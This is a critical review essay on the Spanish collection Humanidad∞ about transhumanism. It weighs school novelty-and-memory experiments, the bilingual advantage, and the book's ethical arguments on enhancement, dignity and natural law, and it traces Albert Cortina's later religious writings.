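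Nombela's prologue also links biotechnology to education, though he does not develop the link. He quotes the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who turns to biotechnology because he thinks teachers have failed to tame the species. The editors take the opposite side in the epilogue, endorsing the biologist Edward O. Wilson's view that culture, the humanities and education, rather than science and technology, make human beings unique. On this reading, Part III presents learning as the alternative to Part II, a way for people to improve themselves without changing their genes.

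José Ignacio Murillo, a philosopher at the University of Navarra, asks whether neuroeducation complements or conflicts with *paideia*, the Greek ideal of forming the whole person. As Cortina and Serra summarise him, his framework for education has three elements: the discovery of human nature, the human being as a person, and the relation between what people produce and their inner life. He concludes that neuroscience and teaching should work together towards openness, harmonious development and creativity. The comparison is useful because teachers can use brain research at most to understand how pupils remember, and need some other way to judge what is worth remembering. Improving pupils' recall of a bad syllabus would make their education worse.

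Francisco Mora, a physician and philosopher who teaches physiology in Madrid and Iowa, argues that emotion is the key to learning and that curiosity plays an important part. The title of his lecture in UIMP's programme, that one can learn only what one loves, is an overstatement. People also learn things they hate, and rats remember where they received a shock. The weaker claim that emotion affects what people remember has wide support, and IBE-UNESCO's *Novelty as a strategy to improve learning* repeats it for teachers.

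### Ballarini's surprise lessons

Fabricio Ballarini's work in schools draws on an idea from animal research. Rats that explore an unfamiliar place shortly before or after a weak lesson remember the lesson better the next day. In the proposed mechanism, called behavioural tagging, learning leaves a temporary tag on the brain cells involved, and novelty makes the brain produce proteins that the tagged cells capture and use to fix the memory. The lesson and the new experience therefore have to happen fairly close together.

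Ballarini, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Memory in Elementary School Children Is Improved by an Unrelated Novel Experience*, tested 1,676 children aged seven to nine at eight schools in Buenos Aires. Teachers read their classes a short story. A stranger also took some classes, without warning, to an unusual part of the school for twenty minutes of science experiments. The next day the children answered ten questions about the story.

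Children who had the science lesson an hour before or after the story remembered the story better. A lesson four hours before or after did not help. The gain appeared in the medium and hard questions. Only about 20% of children in ordinary classes got the hard ones right. Just walking to the other room and back did not help, nor did a science lesson the children knew about in advance. An unfamiliar music lesson worked, but the same lesson had no effect once the children had had it twice.

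If the effect is real, it gives Mora less support than the editors' arrangement of the chapters suggests. The surprise could come an hour after the children had heard the story, so they did not have to love it or even find it more interesting. The researchers doubt that greater arousal explains the result, and they admit they could not show that proteins were responsible in children. The editors do not mention this reservation when they quote Ballarini's statement that novelty generates such proteins.

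Ramirez Butavand, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result in *Novelty Improves the Formation and Persistence of Memory in a Naturalistic School Scenario*. In their study, 490 pupils aged twelve to fifteen copied a complicated figure and later drew it from memory. Pupils who had a new lesson an hour before or after the copying remembered it better, and the advantage was still there 45 days later. After a surprise sex education class, pupils scored 65% higher than the control group two days later.

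That is a remarkably large gain for one unrelated lesson, and the design gives reason for caution. The researchers assigned an entire class to each condition, so a class that happened to draw well, or had a better morning, would look like one that had benefited from novelty. They also analysed the pupils as independent, although pupils in the same class had shared a room and a teacher. The 2013 experiment has a milder version of the problem, though swapping the groups two weeks later partly made up for it. Ballarini is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

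Independent tests in adults have given unfavorable results. In *Novel immersive virtual reality experiences do not produce retroactive memory benefits*, Quent and Henson found that a first visit to a virtual kitchen did not improve memory for words learned just before it. They then worked with Judith Schomaker, whose own experiments had found a benefit, on a larger study with a plan registered in advance. In that study, *Proactive and retroactive effects of novelty and rest on memory* (Raza, Schomaker and colleagues, 2025), 744 adults learned sixteen words. Most also explored a virtual landscape for five minutes before or after learning the words. Some were seeing it for the first time, and others had seen it the previous day.

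| What participants did | Words recalled soon after | Words recalled next day |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a new place before learning | 34% | 21% |
| Explored a familiar place before learning | 34% | 21% |
| Explored a new place after learning | 33% | 22% |
| Explored a familiar place after learning | 34% | 23% |
| Rested before and after learning | 39% | 24% |

Novelty made no difference, while quiet rest gave a small advantage on the first test. This is the best-designed study of the group, but it doesn't refute Ballarini, because its participants explored within minutes of learning the words. Ramirez Butavand and colleagues had also found no benefit from novelty immediately before or after learning, only when the gap was an hour. A proper test would assign dozens of classes at random, keep the one-hour gap and be run by researchers with no stake in the result. Until then, a teacher loses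 little by trying a surprise lesson, since it takes twenty minutes and the children will probably enjoy it.

The editors do not name the 2013 paper, but it is very likely the basis of Ballarini's chapter, because they mention behavioural tagging, novelty and surprising results in primary classrooms. The 2020 paper was published after the book.

### Duñabeitia and the bilingual advantage

In their chapter, Jon Andoni Duñabeitia and Yuriem Fernández, psychologists at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language, try to debunk some "neuromyths", popular but false beliefs about the brain. Duñabeitia had already tested one appealing belief, held by many psychologists, that bilingual children become better at ignoring distractions in general because they constantly practise suppressing the language they are not using.

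Duñabeitia and colleagues (2014), in *The Inhibitory Advantage in Bilingual Children Revisited*, compared 252 bilingual children with 252 closely matched children who spoke one language. The children did a Stroop task, in which they had to name the colour a word was printed in while ignoring the word's meaning, and a similar task with numbers. The two groups performed equally well at every age. In the same year, Antón, Duñabeitia and colleagues found no difference on an attention test between 180 bilingual children and 180 who spoke one language.

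The matching matters because bilingual and monolingual families often differ in income, schooling or migration, any of which could produce an apparent advantage. In a later and much larger study of 4,524 American children aged nine and ten, Dick and colleagues (2019) also found no evidence that bilingual children had better executive function, the set of abilities that includes ignoring distractions.

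Some researchers still defend an advantage for particular skills or groups, but any general effect in children must be small. The title of the 2014 paper ends with "myth or reality?", which fits the chapter's aim, although Cortina and Serra's summary does not say which studies the chapter uses. They say the chapter demonstrates the brain's extraordinary plasticity through reading and languages, but the Stroop results do not show this. Whatever the experiments show, parents have reason to want a child to grow up with Basque and Spanish if that lets the child talk to both grandmothers.

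## What ethical framework does the book offer, and does it hold up?

The ethics of *Humanidad∞* starts from the two newspaper articles of September 2013, which Cortina and Serra reprinted in their first volume. Cortina relies on natural law, the doctrine that people can work out right and wrong by reasoning about human nature and the order of the world. He calls it the foundation of both legislation and a universal ethics. Conscience, moral principles and an "advanced and just" democracy would then set absolute limits on technology, so that a few posthumans could never dominate everyone else.

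Cortina doesn't explain what should happen if natural law and a democratic decision conflict. For example, a parliament might vote, after a fair debate, to allow memory implants for healthy adults. If natural law takes precedence over the vote, somebody has to decide what natural law requires, and he doesn't say who. If the vote stands, a newly elected parliament could change the limits.

Serra makes two main objections to enhancement. In the long run, human beings as they are now would disappear, perhaps after a period of submission to posthumans. And the rich would probably get enhancements first, leaving the majority out. Solving one problem makes the other worse. If a government ended the inequality by giving everybody enhancements, the present species would disappear sooner. The objection about inequality is easier to defend, because the people left out would suffer. It is harder to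 name a victim if human beings gradually have descendants very unlike themselves and nobody kills or enslaves anyone.

### Feasibility, dignity and fragility

In his prologue to Cortina and Serra's 2016 collection, César Nombela asks whether what transhumanists propose is possible before he asks whether it is ethical. He accepts that biotechnology can alter genes for health reasons, but doubts that it could redirect a person's whole development, including their spiritual faculties. His example of overreach is Edward O. Wilson's forecast that humanity will take godlike control of its destiny and alter even the emotions. The editors, however, endorse Wilson in the epilogue.

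Asking about feasibility first avoids a lot of argument over things that may never exist, but what is feasible changes. Nombela himself quotes the geneticist Marshall Nirenberg, who warned in 1967 that people might learn to program their own cells long before they had weighed the long-term consequences. If Nirenberg was right, a proposal that looks impossible today still needs an ethical answer, preferably before it becomes possible.

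Nombela would reject anything that violates dignity, by which he means the value of every member of the species and the recognition of everyone's rights. He also borrows a distinction from the biologist Andrés Moya. In "Faustian" science, researchers try any modification of human beings in pursuit of marvels, with no more control than "let's see what happens". In "Promethean" science, they keep studying living things until people understand them well enough to take the future into their own hands. Moya explains human beings entirely through evolution, so readers can use the distinction without sharing Nombela's wider worldview. However, it only separates patient scientists from reckless ones, and both may end up making the same changes. A team that studied the genome for fifty years before redesigning it would be Promethean, so Nombela would need some other reason to object.

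Francesc Torralba contributes the idea of fragility, which the editors call the touchstone of a truly human moral judgment. In a passage from his chapter, which Arana (2022) quotes in *Desafíos antropológicos del transhumanismo*, Torralba writes that people are unfinished beings, "called to become what we are not yet", but that it is a mistake to think technology can overcome their finitude and mortality. A transhumanist could accept the first claim. The second is a prediction about what technology can do, and it counts against promises of immortality but not against a drug that adds thirty healthy years, because people who took it would still be mortal.

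To derive a limit from human fragility, Torralba would have to show that some fragility is worth keeping. That claim has some support, since people learn patience and compassion by looking after one another. But doctors reduce fragility every day, and nobody expects them to preserve some of it so that people can develop these virtues.

Elena Postigo offers the most usable part of the framework. She examines enhancement under four headings: the protection and integrity of human life, the individual's freedom and autonomy, justice, and responsibility towards future generations. According to the editors, she doesn't tie herself to one philosophical account of the human being. These considerations can conflict, though. Parents who edit an embryo to prevent a fatal disease protect a life, but they also make a permanent choice for someone who can't consent, and for that person's descendants. Postigo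 lists everything they should consider but doesn't rank the considerations.

The editors add that she wants to return to the meaning of person, nature, freedom and dignity in order to oppose radical enhancement. As they describe it, she starts her inquiry with the conclusion already decided. Someone who examined those concepts with an open mind might approve of some radical enhancements.

In the epilogue, Cortina and Serra call for a broad public debate and for a "global ethic" that respects inalienable dignity. They place it under the principles of liberty, equality and fraternity, which Serra had invoked in 2013. They also want people to protect the weakest and direct progress toward the good of all. This partly settles the conflict between natural law and democracy, because many constitutions already prevent voters from abolishing basic rights by a simple majority while letting them argue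 about what those rights require. The editors would still need to name some enhancements that dignity rules out.

### Advanced humanism

Advanced humanism is Cortina's alternative to transhumanism. In the course paper, he describes it as a worldview with an ethical and spiritual basis that complements science without discrediting it. He holds that human beings unite spirit and matter and perfect themselves by being open to the transcendent, which he also calls the infinite and the eternal. He takes the idea of "integral ecology" from Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*, which warns against seeking a purely technical remedy for each environmental problem. He also quotes the priest Jaime de Cendra, who says that people can reach transcendence only through love. Cortina expects a backlash if technology develops without ethics, perhaps with communities of "humanish" who live apart from enhancement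 as the Amish do from much modern machinery.

Cortina's view is closer to transhumanism than he suggests. In the 1957 passage he quotes, Julian Huxley imagined man remaining man but transcending himself by realising new possibilities of his nature. Cortina could accept nearly all of that, but he disagrees with Huxley about the means and about whether there is anything beyond nature to reach.

His definition of enhancement as "perfecting the human project" causes a further difficulty, because "perfecting" already implies approval. On this definition, nobody can sensibly ask whether an enhancement is harmful, because a harmful one wouldn't perfect anything. The European Parliament workshop's definition, which he criticised for its focus on performance, leaves that question open. His criticism is fair, since a drug that lets an employee work sixteen hours a day improves performance and may ruin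 the rest of that person's life. But he could have kept the neutral definition and made this criticism as an ethical argument.

### Four classes of technology and one implant

Cortina does make such distinctions when he lists four classes of technology that a global ethic should help people tell apart. Suppose a paralysed person controls a robotic arm through electrodes in the brain, as two patients did in the 2012 trial, and a healthy person then asks for the same implant to control an extra arm.

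| Cortina's class | Paralysed person | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|
| Serves integral human development | Probably, if it restores independence | Possibly, if a surgeon uses it to save lives |
| Relieves a disability due to illness or accident | Yes | No |
| Greatly boosts a healthy person's performance | No | Yes |
| Has plainly undesirable effects | Yes, if a company misuses the brain data | Yes, for the same reason |

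The paralysed person's case is easy, because Cortina says technology may "legitimately" overcome such a disability. His wording covers illness and accident but not someone born without arms, which is an odd omission given that his next book was about disability. The healthy person's case falls under performance, where Cortina gives no verdict and says only that not everything people can do will be good for them. Yet this is the class that transhumanists and their critics argue about, since hardly anyone opposes integral development or defends plainly harmful technology.

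The classes also overlap. A surgeon with a third arm would be a healthy person with boosted performance, and her patients might well think she was serving humanity. A regulator would therefore have to judge each use of the implant rather than approve or ban it by class. That is workable, since doctors already prescribe a drug to one patient and refuse it to another, but they need a reason for treating the two differently.

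Postigo's headings can supply an answer without appealing to transcendence or the human project. Brain surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection, which a paralysed person may reasonably accept for the sake of independence. A surgeon has good grounds to refuse someone who merely wants an extra arm. If a safe, removable headset could do the same job, those grounds would disappear, and respect for autonomy would favour letting an informed adult choose. Justice would still matter, because employers might start to prefer applicants with the device, and people who refused it could then miss out on work. A sensible law might allow the headset and forbid employers to require it.

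### Could posthumans have dignity?

Nombela wants to protect human dignity from technology, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that becoming posthuman would threaten it. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Dignity can be a moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect. It can also be an excellence that people have to different degrees, such as nobility of character. He argues that posthumans could have both. A longer life or a better memory would not take away anyone's right to respect, and posthumans might even behave better than people do now.

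In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) developed the second meaning of dignity, which he took from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. A critic replied in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008) that Kolnai would almost certainly have opposed transhumanism. Even if that is true, Bostrom can use Kolnai's concept without sharing his politics. The more serious danger is that unenhanced people might come to have less of this kind of dignity than enhanced people. They would then depend on dignity as equal moral status, the meaning Nombela needs.

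Francis Fukuyama fears that equality would collapse if people gave up the idea of a unique human dignity. Bostrom answers that Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without anyone else losing it. That history is encouraging, but in each case the powerful admitted people who had less power. Posthumans would be more powerful than ordinary people, who would depend on their goodwill.

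Bostrom also has a reply to the fear of domination that Cortina and Serra expressed in 2013. He points out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could, in principle, gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. He expects a continuum of modified people rather than two hostile species. This argument works well for modest differences, since tall and short people live under the same laws and need one another, but a being that could take over the planet would not need anyone else. Bostrom treats that case separately and says that the being's creator would have a duty to make sure it was humane. So he and Cortina agree about the extreme case, which is the one Cortina had in mind.

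Habermas worries about children whose parents selected their genes. Bostrom argues that they would have as much choice as anyone whose genes came by chance, and more if the changes widened their abilities. He notes that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of psychological harm. But parents who used IVF had not designed their children's talents, so the comparison doesn't fully address Habermas's worry.

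The book's contributors could grant that posthumans would have dignity. Arana is attached to traditional religion and defends the idea of a human essence, but he is convinced that Neanderthals were human and that a future "homo ciberneticus" would share the same essence. Nombela could agree with him and still condemn the way such a being was made, just as a reckless experiment is wrong even though a child born from it has full dignity. He would have to give up any claim that a posthuman life is undignified in itself. Serra would have to concede more, because if our successors share the human essence, it is much less clear that humanity has disappeared.

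### Limits for people who do not believe

In their introduction to the 2015 volume, Cortina and Serra wrote that life evolves from transcendence and aspires to unite with it, though they admitted this might sound provocative in a materialist and secular culture. But a limit on what everyone may do needs reasons that everyone can weigh. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez has pointed out that appeals to a "natural order" have no force for people who don't believe in one, including nearly every transhumanist. He also said in his interview with Telos (2025) that nobody can now fix principles for all time, because nobody knows what future generations will value.

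A believer can reply that people often support the same rule for different reasons. Christians and atheists can both oppose slavery without either converting the other. Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor of ethics in Valencia (not the book's editor, Albert Cortina), offers a good test of how much of the framework would hold without transcendence.

Adela Cortina (2022), in *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, starts, like Nombela, by asking what science supports. She says that longer life and better health in old age are real prospects, but that immortality and superintelligence go beyond what experience can check, so presenting them as science is a deception. She is too quick here, because some of these forecasts have dates. Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity, for example, can be checked in 2046.

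She then asks whose interests the promises serve. She follows Habermas, who argued in 1968 that science and technology can become an ideology that justifies domination. She suspects powerful companies of using impossible promises to raise money. Adela Cortina (2026) continues this criticism in *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, where she writes that the large technology firms keep public interest in AI alive by announcing astonishing innovations.

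Her positive argument is that people become persons by recognising one another as partners in dialogue whose dignity has no price. The people a technology affects should therefore decide about it together, in open discussion and with reliable information. She also asks whether anyone can have a duty to create a superior species if everyone else might become slaves with no chance of revolt. The Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could at least choose between the happy world and the human one. She concludes that building a mysterious and irreversible society is never an ethical imperative. This is a good answer to transhumanists who claim a moral duty to enhance the species, but a weaker one to those who ask only for permission.

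She arrives at much of what the book's contributors want without mentioning God: suspicion of inflated promises, concern for equality, and public debate. But she can't guarantee the result of that debate. Well-informed citizens might approve the healthy person's implant, and future generations can't take part. Albert Cortina wants limits that no vote can remove, which require a firmer basis than dialogue.

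Her remarks on AI, which draw on López de Mántaras, have aged in the same way as his. In this article, which began as a 2019 talk, she thought machines were highly unlikely to develop human-like general intelligence, and probably couldn't, because they have no bodies. She classed the systems of the time as tools for specific tasks. Her argument about who should decide doesn't depend on that forecast, and it is more urgent if the forecast was wrong.

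### Albert Cortina's later position

For a while after *Humanidad∞*, Albert Cortina seemed to be looking for common ground. In his 2017 book *Humanismo avanzado*, Díez Bosch (2017) reports in *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo*, Cortina based his proposal on Christian humanism. But he wanted a universal ethic that would unite the principles and values of all humanity. He accepted enhancement within limits, which he summed up with Saint Paul's maxim that everything is permitted to us, but not everything is good for us.

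In an interview with El Correo Gallego (2018), he proposed a universal declaration of human values, which people would reach through a "global ethic". This was his best answer to Diéguez, because people of many beliefs could negotiate such a declaration and be bound by it without sharing a theology. Hogar de la Madre's *Transhumanismo* (2018) introduced him to its religious readers as someone now working to preserve the human condition against transhumanism.

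Albert Cortina and Miquel-Àngel Serra end *Humanidad∞* by inviting readers to build a global ethic, but by November 2019 Cortina had turned against the phrase. In *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge*, an article from that month that the Catholic site Exaudi republished in September 2025, he follows the writer Marguerite Peeters in warning that global ethics conceals an anti-Christian agenda. He contrasts it with a universal ethics grounded in natural law. He might say that he had always meant the latter, but he doesn't explain the change.

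In the same article he reports Diéguez's objection fairly. He responds that Christian theology should now discuss how human nature will change at the Millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ. This more or less concedes the point, because someone who doubts that there is a natural order won't accept the Book of Revelation in its place. He then asks whether the Antichrist will use superintelligence to dominate humanity. He also treats as genuine an 1871 letter in which the Freemason Albert Pike supposedly planned three world wars. In his summary of the plan, the second war was to exploit political Zionism, a term nobody used until about 1890.

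He has kept his earlier ideas. In February 2020 the website Frontiere carried Cortina and Serra's 2013 passage on natural law and democracy under the heading of advanced humanism. In 2024 he spoke to a meeting of Spanish bishops and theologians, where, according to Exaudi's *A look at Transhumanism from Theology*, he linked transhumanism to power and asked for a balanced, ethical use of new technology. In October 2025 Exaudi published his article "Immortality: A Christian Transhumanism?" He now writes and speaks largely for people who share his faith, so he does not have to defend his appeal to transcendence to them. A parliament deciding on an implant for a healthy person would get more help from Postigo's four headings.
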